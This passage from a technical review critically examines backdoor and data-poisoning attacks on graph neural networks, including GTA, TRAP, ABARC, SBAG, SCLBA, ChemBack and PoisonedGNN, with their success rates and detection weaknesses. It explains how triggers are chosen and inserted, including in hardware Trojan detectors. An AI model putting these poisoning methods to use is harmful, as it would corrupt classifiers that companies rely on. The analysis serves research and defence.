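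The generator surprisingly needs less data than a single trigger, even though it has more to learn. Xi and colleagues attribute its higher success to exploiting the characteristics of individual graphs, but this doesn't explain why it needs less data. With 0.2% of AIDS, the attacker has four molecules. Only a fifth of the dataset belongs to the target class, so a random draw of four would contain no target-class molecule about 41% of the time, and the attack loss can't be computed without one. The researchers may have drawn samples that included both classes, which would give the attacker slightly more help than the percentage suggests.

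In node classification, where the trigger sits inside one network of thousands of nodes, the tailored trigger beat the optimised universal one by 21.1 points on a Bitcoin network and 9.5 on a Facebook network. Xi and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the size and more complicated structure of these networks. This fits the idea behind tailoring, but size alone doesn't predict the advantage in graph classification. Tailoring added less on Malware than on Toxicant, although Malware graphs average 606 nodes and Toxicant graphs average 19.

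### Does a universal trigger leave more to find?

The stealth figures only partly support the second criticism. The tailored trigger reduced clean accuracy less than the optimised universal one did on Fingerprint and Malware, but more on AIDS and Toxicant. None of the differences exceeds 1.2 percentage points, which on Malware is two or three programs in a test sample of about 204.

The average degree difference compares each graph's average degree before and after the attack. By this measure, the tailored trigger changed graphs less than the optimised universal trigger did on Fingerprint and AIDS. It changed them about a quarter more on Toxicant and more than three times as much on Malware, though both triggers' changes on Malware were tiny.

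These values are hard to interpret as numbers of edges. A complete trigger can only add edges, so 0.0028 on Fingerprint graphs, which have about eight nodes, would mean about one new edge per 90 graphs. But a complete trigger with three nodes must add at least one edge to every graph that contains no triangle, and many Fingerprint graphs probably contain no triangle, since they average fewer edges than nodes. The trigger may have had only two nodes, or the measure may involve some rescaling. Comparing triggers on the same dataset is safer than relying on the values themselves.

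Even a precise degree measure would miss much of what a defender could see. A trigger that deletes one edge and adds another leaves the average degree unchanged. The measure also ignores node features, which GTA rewrites in every trigger. Most importantly, it evaluates each graph separately, while universal triggers are criticized for creating a pattern across graphs. A direct test would be to search a collection of attacked graphs for repeated subgraphs and compare how many of each kind appear.

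Tailoring would not necessarily defeat such a search. The generator is a fixed function, so two molecules receive the same trigger if the attack selects the same fragment in the same surroundings, and molecules share many fragments. The experiment with fresh random triggers on Twitter also showed that triggers with different edges can share a statistical signature, and GTA's triggers must have something in common that the altered GNN responds to.

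A fixed trigger's exposure also depends on how the attacker plants it. If it is planted through crowdsourced data, it appears in perhaps 5% of the company's training graphs, where a defender has many copies to compare. GTA puts no triggers in the victim's training data, and neither would a universal trigger planted through a pre-trained GNN. In both cases, triggers would appear only in the graphs that the attacker later submits, so a universal trigger used this way would be much less exposed than the original attack.

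Xi and colleagues varied trigger size from two to six nodes. Every version of the attack succeeded more often with a larger trigger, but size mattered less for the tailored trigger than for the universal ones. An attacker who tailors triggers can therefore use smaller ones and succeed as often, which is the best evidence that tailoring makes the attack stealthier. Larger triggers also lowered clean accuracy, by less than 3.6%, which the researchers attributed to the model needing more of its capacity to recognise them.

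### What features and control of the model contribute

The cruder universal trigger is a complete subgraph, the shape that Zhang and colleagues rejected as too easy to find. It succeeded at least 80% of the time with 1% of the data, and optimising its edges as well added 2.8 to 7.2 points. Tailoring the trigger to each graph added at most 14.3 points at this sample size, so universal triggers already achieved most of GTA's success rate.

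All three versions have two advantages over the original attack. The original attack changes only edges, while GTA can also set feature values to whatever the GNN responds to most strongly. The original attack also leaves training to the company, while GTA controls the model's pre-training. Xi and colleagues always combined the two advantages in the comparison above, so their results don't separate the effects of each.

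Later experiments by other researchers roughly indicate how much GTA's success depends on features and on control of the model. In *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a version of GTA that optimises only edges. Its success rate on AIDS was 48% to 62%, compared with 99% for the full attack. Features seem to matter a lot on molecules, where they identify the atoms. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* used GTA's triggers only to poison training data for a GraphSAGE model on 1,361 Windows programs, and they succeeded just 16% of the time. Xi and colleagues, who controlled the pre-trained model, reported 100% for GraphSAGE on a collection of the same size and class balance. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to control.

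In both cases, the loss is larger than the advantage GTA's tailored trigger had over its universal one on the same kind of data. An attacker who could rewrite features or supply the model would probably gain more from doing either than from adapting a fixed subgraph to each graph.

### Five edge changes chosen with a surrogate

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* presents TRAP, an attack that tailors its triggers without control of the model. Each trigger is a set of edge changes, five by default, which can be anywhere in the graph and need not form a connected pattern. To choose them, the attacker trains a surrogate GCN to stand in for the unknown model.

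The attacker takes graphs from outside the target class, gives them the target label, and calculates how the surrogate's error on that label would respond to a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix. This response is the gradient. A positive gradient means that the error falls if the entry gets smaller, as when the attacker deletes an edge. A negative gradient means that the error falls if the entry gets larger, as when they add one. TRAP combines both cases in one score for each pair of nodes *u* and *v*:

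$$S(u,v) = \nabla_{uv}\,(2a_{uv} - 1)$$

where *a* is 1 if the pair has an edge and 0 if not. Suppose the gradient in propanol is 0.3 for the bond between carbon and oxygen, and −0.4 for the unbonded pair made up of the first carbon and the oxygen. The scores are 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and −0.4 × −1 = 0.4. With a budget of one change, the attacker adds an edge between the first carbon and the oxygen. If the budget were two, they would also delete the original bond.

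TRAP picks all five changes from one calculation, so it doesn't account for how the first change affects the value of the others. This saves computation but makes the scores less reliable on small graphs, where each change has a large effect. Five changes equal about two thirds of the number of edges in an average Fingerprint graph, 28% in an average FRANKENSTEIN molecule, and 0.3% in an average Windows program. The researchers call the perturbations small, but that description fits only the Windows programs.

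The attacker adds the altered graphs to the training data with their false labels, and the company trains any model it chooses. In the experiments, the poisoned graphs amount to 5% of the whole dataset. The clean training data is 70% of the dataset, so the poisoned graphs make up 6.7% of the graphs the model trains on.

The researchers note that these altered graphs resemble adversarial examples, which often fool models other than the one used to create them. They suggest this may be why the attack transfers from the surrogate to other GNNs. Some of the attacked graphs might therefore be misclassified even without poisoning.

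An experiment with different amounts of poisoned data shows that poisoning does contribute to the attack's success. On FRANKENSTEIN, the success rate against a GCN rose from about 60% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 96% at 7%. The number of edge changes per test graph stayed the same, so the increase must come mainly from training. Against GIN, the success rate was already about 95% at a poisoning rate of 1%, which could mean that a few poisoned graphs are enough or that the edge changes work almost by themselves. Testing the edge changes on a GIN trained only on clean data would distinguish these explanations.

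### Changing features and keeping the edges

ABARC, an attack by Dong and colleagues, leaves every edge in place and changes node features instead. It picks a random 20% of each graph's nodes, rounded up. For each feature, it gives all the chosen nodes the same value, which is the graph's average plus an offset. The attacker makes the offset as large as three constraints allow.

- The cosine similarity between all the graph's features before and after the change must stay above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the main graph-classification tests.
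- The new value must lie within the range of values that the feature already has.
- The new value must be of the right type, so a feature that takes only whole numbers stays a whole number.

The attack doesn't need a surrogate, because the attacker can calculate all of this from the graph itself. Dong and colleagues assume the attacker has 1% of the dataset and can put altered graphs with the target label into the training data. They report success rates of at least 96.4% on three datasets when there is no defence.

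The paper's worked example raises doubts about how reasonable the constraints are. It uses a molecule with ten atoms, each described by its atomic number, its valence and two coordinates. The attack selects two atoms and gives both the values 6, 1, 15.6427 and 9.0303. The similarity is 0.7033, just above the example's threshold of 0.7. Each value satisfies the constraints, but the two atoms would now occupy the same point. A defender could catch this trigger by checking whether any two atoms have the same coordinates.

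The values also can't all be atomic numbers. The ten values average 1.7 and the largest is 10, so the other nine add up to 7, but nine atomic numbers would add up to at least 9. The values are more likely arbitrary codes for types of atom, in which case their average has no chemical meaning and a whole-number result is just another code.

The constraints check each feature separately and don't compare nodes with one another, so they don't detect that the trigger leaves about a fifth of the nodes in every attacked graph with exactly the same features. A defender could search for this repetition even though the repeated values vary from graph to graph. Repeated values would be less suspicious for a feature such as atom type, which many atoms share anyway.

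ABARC also needs features that the attacker can set independently of the edges. It would have no such feature to change in the original attack's Bitcoin, Twitter and COLLAB experiments, where the only feature is node degree, which the edges determine.

### Access before and during the attack

The four attacks differ in what they require during training and in how much work each new graph takes.

| Attack | What the attacker controls in training | Extra model or data | Work for each attacked graph |
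|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subgraph | Some training graphs and their labels | None | Insert the stored subgraph |
| GTA | The pre-trained GNN | A small labelled sample from the victim's task | Run the generator and search for a subgraph |
| TRAP | Some training graphs and their labels | A surrogate and the data to train it | Calculate a gradient for every pair of nodes |
| ABARC | Some training graphs and their labels | None | Calculate averages and allowed offsets |

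Poisoning with TRAP or ABARC requires the same kind of access as the original attack, so tailoring triggers does not in itself require control of the model. A GTA attacker doesn't need access to the victim's data, but has to persuade the victim to adopt the attacker's GNN.

A fixed subgraph takes less work to use at test time than a tailored trigger. Someone who runs fake accounts can decide in advance which accounts will follow one another, and can give the same instructions to accomplices who know nothing about GNNs. With GTA or TRAP, they need a copy of the generator or surrogate and a nearly complete picture of the graph before they can compute the trigger. The social network may also change after they compute it and before the company classifies the account. New contacts could make a different trigger preferable, whereas the fixed subgraph remains correct as long as its own edges stay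 in place.

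## Triggers that already occur in the data

All the attacks described so far change the graph's edges, nodes or feature values. A semantic trigger is a feature that some natural inputs already have, so the attacker can plant the backdoor by changing labels alone. The idea comes from image recognition. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) used green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of striped walls as triggers, which appear in 30, 21 and 12 images of the CIFAR dataset respectively. The attacker doesn't have to alter the car or the photograph at test time. Dai, Xiong and Cao applied the idea to graph classification in *A semantic backdoor attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their attack, SBAG, uses a type of node as the trigger, such as the bromine atoms in a set of molecules.

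### Choosing an atom and relabelling molecules

For each node type, the attacker counts the training graphs outside the target class that contain it, then chooses the type whose count is closest to the number of graphs they intend to relabel. Dai, Xiong and Cao illustrate this with the AIDS dataset, which has 38 node types. The table shows how many molecules contain each of five types.

| Node type | Target class (400 molecules) | Other class (1,600 molecules) |
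|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1,570 |
| 1 | 385 | 1,177 |
| 7 | 42 | 49 |
| 8 | 50 | 10 |
| 37 | 0 | 1 |

At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attacker can relabel 40 of the 2,000 molecules. The attacker chooses type 7 as the trigger because the number of molecules that contain it but lack the target label, 49, is the closest to 40. Before the attack, 42 of the 91 molecules with this type (46%) have the target label. Relabeling 40 more raises this to 82 (90%), and the other nine contradict the rule that the attacker wants the model to learn.

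This choice does not account for how often the type occurs in the target class. Of the 60 molecules that contain type 8, 50 already have the target label, so the attacker could remove every exception by falsely labeling the other ten. With type 8 as the trigger, far fewer natural molecules would set off the backdoor, which could help or hinder the attacker, depending on their goal.

The meaning of the target label is not entirely clear. Dai, Xiong and Cao call the target class inactive, but *Stochastic Graphlet Embedding* (2017) lists 400 active and 1,600 inactive molecules for this dataset. By those numbers, the attack makes the classifier label inactive molecules as active.

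To decide which 40 of the 49 molecules to relabel, the attacker trains a clean scoring model. For each candidate, they set the features of all trigger nodes to zero, keep the edges, and measure how much the model's confidence in the true label changes:

$$\text{score} = \lvert f_{\text{score}}(g) - f_{\text{score}}(g') \rvert$$

Here *g* is the original graph and *g*′ is the version with the trigger nodes blanked out. If the model's confidence that a molecule is inactive drops from 95% to 60% when its bromine atoms are blanked out, the score is 0.35. A drop from 95% to 93% gives a score of 0.02. The attacker relabels the molecules with the highest scores, assuming that the trigger nodes already matter most in them.

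The scoring probably contributes little, because the first step picks a type with about as many candidates as the attacker needs. In the example, the scoring only determines which nine molecules keep their true label. It also uses an absolute value, so it does not distinguish atoms that support the true label from atoms that count against it. Dai, Xiong and Cao do not compare their selection with a random one.

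The company then trains its classifier as usual. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, but must be able to read the whole training set and change the labels of graphs that other people supplied. A dishonest annotator could do this, but the malicious users in the original attack's crowdsourcing scenario could not, because they control only their own submissions. They could submit bromine-containing molecules with false labels, but honest users' bromine molecules would remain as counterexamples.

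Attacks that change only labels can also target single nodes. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) uses a combination of existing node features as the trigger. The attacker activates the backdoor by raising those features to the largest value in the graph.

### Success on untouched and altered graphs

SBAG has two success rates, one for each way of activating the backdoor. The first covers unmodified test graphs from outside the target class that already contain the trigger type. The second covers test graphs without that type. The attacker inserts it into these graphs by overwriting the features of randomly chosen nodes, without changing any edges. The attacker overwrites about as many nodes as the average number of trigger nodes in graphs that naturally have them. All accuracies and success rates in the table are percentages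 for a GCN.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Success, unmodified graphs | Nodes overwritten (share of average graph) | Success, altered graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 3% | 98.83 | 98.23 | 99.9 | 2 (13%) | 99.87 |
| NCI1 | 3% | 67.52 | 70.96 | 99.9 | 3 (10%) | 99.9 |
| PROTEINS | 3% | 70.70 | 70.94 | 99.9 | 16 (41%) | 82.02 |
| ENZYMES | 5% | 40.28 | 32.91 | 99.9 | 11 (34%) | 87.96 |

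The first success rate is based on very few graphs. Type 7 occurs in 49 AIDS molecules outside the target class, so a test set with a fifth of the data contains about ten of them. Ten graphs can't produce a rate of 99.9%, so that figure presumably stands for 100%. Dai, Xiong and Cao report a success rate of 93.64% for a poisoning rate of 2%, which also fits groups of this size. It is, for example, the average of 11 out of 11, 10 out of 11 and 9 out of 10. Even 36 successes in 36 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 92%.

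Lower poisoning rates gave much lower success on unmodified graphs. At a 1% poisoning rate, the success rate was 20.77% on AIDS, 78.64% on NCI1, 43.89% on PROTEINS and 32.38% on ENZYMES. More false labels should strengthen the backdoor, but under the selection rule, changing the poisoning rate can also change the trigger. The rise from 20.77% to 99.9% on AIDS may therefore involve a change from one kind of atom to another as the trigger.

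The second success rate is calculated from more graphs. By this measure, overwriting a few atoms is enough on molecules. On AIDS, overwriting one atom succeeded 97.96% of the time, and overwriting two succeeded 99.87% of the time. On PROTEINS and ENZYMES, overwriting one node fewer than in the table lowered success by about one percentage point, but the attacker still had to overwrite at least a third of an average graph.

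The researchers attribute the lower rates on these two datasets to more complex graph structures. Alternatively, the model may have also learned other features of graphs with a natural trigger, which randomly placed trigger nodes would not reproduce. A clean classifier may also already give many of the graphs with a natural trigger the target label. Dai, Xiong and Cao don't report how a clean classifier labels either kind of test graph, so their results lack the control that made the Twitter figures for the original attack informative.

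The reported accuracies are also too favourable to the attacker. Dai, Xiong and Cao remove test graphs that contain the trigger but belong outside the target class before measuring the backdoored model's accuracy, and those are the graphs it gets wrong. On AIDS, 3% of the test set would be 12 molecules. If we put them back and count all 12 as errors, accuracy falls from 98.23% to about 95.3%, which is 3.5 percentage points below the clean model instead of 0.6. A company that tested the backdoored model on correctly labelled molecules would see about 19 errors in 400, compared with five for the clean model, and most of the 19 would involve the same atom.

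Even without a backdoor, SBAG's NCI1 classifier reached only 67.52% accuracy. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda et al., 2019) compares five GNNs, trained under identical conditions, with a baseline that only counts atom types and ignores bonds. On NCI1, the baseline reached 69.8% and the GNNs 76.0% to 80.0%. SBAG's model scored below the baseline, so it apparently learned little from the bonds. Such a classifier may be unusually easy to attack through atom types. On PROTEINS, none of the five GNNs beat the baseline, which suggests that better models may also depend mainly on node types there.

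### Rare atoms under true labels

Sun and Dai removed the false labels in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*. To choose a node type, their clean-label attack, SCLBA, uses degree centrality, which is a node's degree divided by the number of other nodes in the graph:

$$DC_i = \frac{d_i}{n-1}$$

For each node type, the attacker adds up this value over all nodes of that type in the training graphs outside the target class, then picks the type with the lowest total. Sun and Dai reason that a type important in those graphs would compete with the association the attacker wants to plant.

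The GTA example uses two small molecules, propanol (C–C–C–O) and methoxyethane (C–O–C–C). In propanol, the carbons have degrees 1, 2 and 2 and the oxygen has degree 1, so the totals are 5/3 for carbon and 1/3 for oxygen. In methoxyethane, they are 4/3 and 2/3. Across both molecules, carbon totals 3 and oxygen totals 1, so oxygen would become the trigger.

Because the method sums centrality values instead of averaging them, it mostly selects for rarity. An atom type found at the centre of one molecule gets a far lower total than one found at the edge of a thousand. In BZR_MD, a set of 306 drug-like molecules, nearly every pair of nodes in a graph is joined, so every node has a centrality close to 1 and the total is in effect a count of the nodes.

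Next, the attacker picks random graphs from the target class and, in each one, replaces the features of one to three random nodes with those of the trigger type. The labels and edges don't change. At test time, the attacker does the same to the graph they want misclassified.

Sun and Dai tested this on five datasets. Their TWITTER dataset consists of 144,033 small graphs made from tweets, with words and emoticons as nodes. It is unrelated to the user networks in the original attack. The success rates are percentages for a GCN, and the last column is a correction explained below.

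| Dataset | Average nodes | One node, 1% poisoned | One node, 3% poisoned | Three nodes, 3% poisoned | One node, 3% poisoned, other classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 15.7 | 97.80 | 98.20 | 100 | 97.8 |
| NCI1 | 29.9 | 74.01 | 96.13 | 99.56 | 92.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 75.51 | 91.16 | 99.65 | 84.0 |
| BZR_MD | 21.3 | 71.61 | 86.45 | 99.68 | 73.6 |
| TWITTER | 4.0 | 98.92 at 3%, 98.69 at 1% | 98.92 | 99.98 | 98.0 |

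The rates for AIDS and BZR_MD indicate that Sun and Dai count all test graphs, including those that already belong to the target class. Every AIDS figure is a multiple of 0.05 points, which is consistent with counting 400 test molecules in five runs, but not with counting only the roughly 320 from the other class. The last column therefore leaves out graphs of the target class, assuming that they keep their label. With one node at a poisoning rate of 1%, the same correction lowers the rates on NCI1, Mutagenicity and BZR_MD to between 45% and 56%. With three nodes at 3%, success stays above 99% on all five datasets. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.65 points in these tests.

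Three trigger nodes are a small change to most of the molecules, but on TWITTER they replace three of the four words in an average tweet. The evaluation, like SBAG's, does not test how a clean classifier labels the altered graphs. The attack also worked on GraphSAGE and GAT, with success rates of at least 98.99% and accuracy drops of up to 1.05 points.

These results are surprisingly good for clean-label poisoning, given that fixed random subgraphs stayed below 60% in the same experiments. The way a GNN reads node types may explain this. Each type usually has its own input (1 for nodes of that type, 0 for all others) and its own weights. Graphs without the type have almost no influence on those weights. If a rare atom appears almost only in poisoned graphs, nearly every error signal that reaches its weights pushes them towards the target label. Edges have no such weights of their own, so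 the model has to learn a random subgraph with weights that the natural structure of every graph also influences.

The number of trigger nodes matters because the GCN's final step averages over all nodes. One atom makes up about 6% of an average AIDS molecule and 3% of an average Mutagenicity molecule, and a single-node trigger works better on AIDS than on Mutagenicity. The attack does worse on BZR_MD than the dataset's graph size would suggest, but a 3% poisoning rate there amounts to only about seven graphs.

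### How natural the poisoned data looks

Both papers call their attack hard to detect because the trigger occurs naturally and the edges do not change, but neither tests this with a detection method. Sun and Dai argue that existing defences would miss SCLBA because they look for unusual structure, and suggest that tools for explaining a model's decisions might expose it. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which measures the traces of backdoors in image classifiers, recommends checking the inputs, the model's internal features and its weights before calling an attack stealthy, but the argument from a natural trigger covers only the inputs.

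The claim about the inputs is correct for SBAG's training graphs. They are all genuine, so a search for odd subgraphs would find nothing. But some labels are false, and these are concentrated in molecules that contain one type of atom. In the AIDS example, 40 of the 82 molecules with type 7 and the target label are mislabelled, so a chemist who retested ten of the 82 would expect to find about five errors.

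SCLBA has no false labels, but its poisoned graphs are less natural. Its selection rule favours rare atom types such as type 37, which occurs in only one of the 2,000 AIDS molecules before poisoning. Poisoning 3% of the training set would put that atom into 48 of the roughly 320 molecules in the target class. A defender could notice this by counting atom types in each class, without training a model.

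Inserting atoms also creates chemical problems, at training time in SCLBA and at test time in both attacks. Bromine normally forms one bond, so if the attacker replaces a carbon atom in the middle of a chain with bromine and keeps its bonds, no one could synthesise the result.

### Innocent graphs that set off the backdoor

A semantic trigger occurs naturally in the data, so the backdoor can fire without any action by the attacker. SBAG's trigger type occurs in 49 of 2,000 AIDS molecules outside the target class. If a laboratory screened a set of 10,000 molecules with the same composition, it would find about 245 such molecules, and the model would misclassify nearly all of them. If the target label means active, the laboratory would test these molecules and find them inactive, and it might notice what they have in common.

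*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) requires that inputs containing a semantic backdoor's trigger be a small subset of all inputs. SBAG meets this condition only at low poisoning rates, because it looks for a type about as common as the share of graphs it relabels. Raising the poisoning rate to strengthen the attack therefore also makes it misfire more often. SCLBA largely avoids this problem by using rare types, but few natural graphs then activate the backdoor, so the attacker has to insert the atoms and loses the main advantage of a semantic trigger.

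Experiments with photographs show that objects other than the trigger can accidentally activate a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested face-recognition models with bandanas or sunglasses as backdoor triggers. More than half of 26 other accessories activated the corresponding bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Other sunglasses rarely activated the sunglasses backdoors at first, because three people in the clean training data wore glasses. After the researchers removed those people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs of test sunglasses activated the backdoor every time.

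Correctly labeled clean examples that resemble the trigger keep a backdoor from responding to similar patterns. SBAG removes most of these examples because it relabels nearly all the graphs that contradict its rule. Even so, a bromine backdoor is unlikely to spread to chlorine, because the two atoms have separate inputs. Spreading is more likely between two pairs of sunglasses in images, which share many pixels.

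A fixed artificial subgraph gives the attacker more control than a trigger that already occurs in the data. In Zhang and colleagues' control experiments, poisoning helped relatively few fraudsters who did not use the trigger, even on Bitcoin, where the trigger is too small to be rare. If the subgraph is unusual enough, the attacker can leave the backdoor inactive while the company tests the model and use it later on graphs of their choice.

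### The node types an attacker needs

SBAG and SCLBA require graphs whose nodes have types that the classifier uses, and the attacker needs enough types to choose from. AIDS has 38, and Errica and colleagues list 37 for NCI1 but only three each for PROTEINS and ENZYMES. *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes the nodes in PROTEINS as larger structural elements (helices, sheets and turns), although Dai, Xiong and Cao describe the nodes of protein graphs as chemical elements. With three types, the attacker can hardly match a trigger to a poisoning rate. Inserting a trigger also means declaring 16 parts of a protein to be, for instance, helices, which is a much bigger claim than declaring one atom to be bromine.

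Many social datasets have no node types. Dai, Xiong and Cao suggest using each user's ID as the node's type, which would make the presence of one account the trigger. That would suit an attacker who owns the account, since any fake user could activate the backdoor by following it. But a classifier that treats every ID as a separate input has learned nothing about accounts created after its training, so a company that screens new users has little reason to build one.

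In the original attack on Bitcoin, Twitter and COLLAB, node degree was the only feature. An attacker could relabel graphs that contain a node of some unusual degree, but could not later insert such a node without changing edges. A fixed subgraph consists only of edges, so it can serve as a trigger on all three datasets.

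## Putting the subgraph into a real object

In the experiments described so far, inserting a trigger means overwriting entries in a file. A real attacker has to change the account, transaction or molecule that the graph describes, so that the company's own software produces the intended edges.

Poisoning the training data can be easier than putting the subgraph into a real object. If a company accepts finished graphs, a malicious contributor can submit graphs of things that do not exist. But at test time, the graph normally describes something the attacker wants to keep using, such as an account or a program.

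### Which edits are possible

The success rates on the common datasets assume that the attacker can add or remove an edge between any two nodes. We can only infer how many of those changes would be possible in practice by considering what an edge represents.

| Data | Meaning of an edge | Adding an edge | Deleting an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social accounts | One account follows another | Possible between accounts the attacker runs | Possible for the attacker's own contacts |
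| Bitcoin transactions | Bitcoin passes from one transaction to another | Possible only with new transactions | Impossible |
| Researchers | Two people have published together | Possible if both agree to publish | Impossible |
| Molecules | A chemical bond | Limited by valence, the number of bonds an atom can form | Produces a different compound, if a stable one exists |
| Programs | One function calls another | Easy if the extra call has no effect | Possible only if the program does not need the call |

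On Twitter, the original attack would mostly require changes to other people's accounts. It picks 13 nodes at random from a graph that averages 63, so it includes the account the attacker wants to disguise only about 21% of the time. Otherwise, all of the roughly 38 connections it adds or deletes are between two of the account's contacts. When the account is among the 13, the trigger has a 93% chance of deleting at least one of its edges. The person at the other end would then no longer be a contact, so a program that rebuilt the network would leave them out.

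A fraudster could instead run 13 accounts that follow one another in the trigger's pattern and connect them all to the account they want to disguise. Because the trigger is fixed, the same 13 accounts can carry it into the graph of every fake user they connect to. But this method attaches the trigger to the graph, whereas the original attack achieved its success rate of 0.82 by replacing part of the graph with it. In the experiment, a trigger node had about 26 edges to the rest of the graph, while each new account would have only one. Adding the accounts would also lower the density of an average graph from 0.52 to about 0.38, while replacement raises it slightly. The classifier might therefore respond quite differently to an attached trigger.

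Nobody can delete a Bitcoin transfer once the blockchain has recorded it, or add one between two past transactions. An attacker could build a small trigger from new transactions, but can extend the graph of an existing transaction only by spending bitcoin they received from it.

The COLLAB trigger is even harder to create. It has 15 researchers and about 84 edges, so one joint paper by all 15 would create too many edges (105). The attacker would need several papers with different groups of authors, and about 21 pairs of the researchers must never have published together. It seems unlikely that anyone would do this to change which branch of physics a classifier assigns.

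In the image datasets used for BadImplant, a program sets the edges, so the attacker would need a picture that the program converts into the original graph plus the trigger. If the trigger has random edges and random feature values, probably no such picture exists.

Features are sometimes easier to change than edges. For example, a user can rewrite their own profile without anyone's cooperation. Dong and colleagues developed their feature-based trigger after finding that, for some graph data, they could modify only the features.

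### Molecules that pass a chemistry check

Nguyen and colleagues measured how many poisoned molecules would survive routine processing before training. Chemists usually store a molecule as a line of text as well as a graph. The researchers' check, ChemGuard, accepts a record if standard chemistry software can turn the text into a valid molecule and its atoms and bonds match the submitted graph.

They tried to poison 10% of the training data and applied the check before training. They also applied it to each test molecule with a trigger, and counted rejected molecules as failures. A program helped the earlier attacks by looking for atoms that could take another bond and choosing chemically consistent bonds. Even so, only 5% to 26% of the attempted poisons from GTA, Motif-Backdoor and two other attacks passed the check.

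The table compares Motif-Backdoor with ChemBack, an attack that Nguyen and colleagues designed to pass the check. The datasets record whether compounds cross the blood-brain barrier (BBBP), inhibit an enzyme (BACE), cause side effects (SIDER) or are toxic (Tox21). All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Motif-Backdoor: success without check | Motif-Backdoor: success with check | Motif-Backdoor: poisons admitted | ChemBack: success with check |
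|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 72.2 | 46.3 | 11.2 | 69.4 |
| BACE | 82.7 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 98.9 |
| SIDER | 83.3 | 51.2 | 7.1 | 99.2 |
| Tox21 | 96.4 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 81.8 |

The SIDER figures for Motif-Backdoor are inconsistent. A success rate of 51% means that at least 51% of the triggered test molecules passed the check, but only 7% of the training poisons did. The researchers split this dataset at random, so similar shares of both groups should pass. The check very likely weakens these attacks, since an invalid molecule can't count as a success, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

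ChemBack attaches a small chemical fragment by a single bond to an atom that can accept another bond. It uses the same fragment, or a small family of fragments, in training and testing, so it works much like a fixed trigger. All its poisoned molecules pass the check, partly because it discards any that fail before submitting them. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points on three of the datasets and by 5.3 points on BBBP.

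A molecule that passes ChemGuard may still be impossible to make, because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, ChemGuard does not cover ease of synthesis or expert review. A more basic problem is that adding a fragment produces a different compound, which might cross the blood-brain barrier even if the original did not, whereas a fake account is still fake after gaining 13 followers. The researchers acknowledge that their similarity measures do not guarantee biological equivalence, so some of the attack's "successes" could be correct predictions.

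### Circuits that keep their function

Chip companies buy parts of their designs from other firms. A malicious supplier could hide a hardware Trojan, a modification that leaks secrets or disrupts the chip, in one of these parts. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) attacks two research tools that use GNNs to check designs. GNN4TJ labels a design as Trojan-infected or Trojan-free, and GNN4IP checks whether one design is a stolen copy of another.

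The researchers first applied the original attack's Erdős–Rényi generator to c17, a tiny benchmark circuit, and got a graph that no longer described a working circuit. Random edges can, for example, make several components drive the same wire, which design rules forbid. Their own trigger is a chain of operations that inverts a signal an even number of times, so the inversions cancel out. They place it just before one of the circuit's outputs, which enlarges the graph without changing the output.

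This trigger isn't strictly fixed, because its length depends on the circuit. When set to 20% of the circuit's nodes, it has about 134 nodes in RS232, a communication circuit, and about 2,800 in AES, an encryption circuit. The classifier therefore has to respond to the repeated pattern rather than to one exact subgraph.

The attacker is also much more powerful than the malicious users in the original scenario, because the attacker is the outside firm that trains the chip company's model. A supplier or manufacturer who knows about the backdoor later adds the trigger to a Trojan-infected or stolen design.

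For the piracy test, Alrahis and colleagues used 74 variants of three small circuits, which form 2,701 pairs. When the trigger made up 2% of the circuit, the attack's success rate rose from 67.4% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 100% at 60%. With both the trigger size and the poisoning rate at 20%, the backdoored model missed every stolen design that contained a trigger and still classified all the clean pairs correctly. All the pairs come from the same three circuits, so these results are weak evidence about other designs.

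Hiding Trojans reduced accuracy much more. The researchers tested AES, RS232 and a microcontroller, PIC, at poisoning rates of 15% to 25%. A trigger of 20% of the circuit succeeded 83% of the time on average, and one of 30% always succeeded. The clean models averaged 82.5% accuracy. On clean circuits, models backdoored with the 20% trigger averaged only 56.7%, and those with a 50% trigger averaged 78.1%. The chip company in this scenario checks a model's accuracy before accepting it, so it would have good reason to reject many of the backdoored models.

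The test sets contain only five circuits each for AES and PIC and eight for RS232. When a defence made the models call every circuit Trojan-free, their accuracy was 20% on AES and PIC and 12.5% on RS232, so each set must contain just one Trojan-free circuit. The success rates are therefore based on 15 infected circuits. A classifier that called every circuit infected would match the clean models' accuracy of 80% on AES and PIC and 87.5% on RS232, so it is doubtful how well GNN4TJ detected Trojans even without the backdoor.

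Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, combined the same trigger with a second model that only detects the trigger. The combined system reports a Trojan if the first model detects one and the second detects no trigger. The attack's success rate was 80% to 87.5% when the trigger was 20% of the circuit and 100% when it was 50%, a size they call "considerably large". An attacker who supplies the whole system evidently doesn't need to poison the Trojan detector.

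The trigger has almost no effect on the finished chip. Alrahis and colleagues ran designs with and without it through standard chip-design software, which removed the redundant chain and produced identical circuits. When they compared layouts for one circuit, they found only minor differences in routing. They acknowledge a simple countermeasure, which is for the company to optimise every design in the same way before giving it to the GNN. The company would probably have to train the GNN on optimised designs too.

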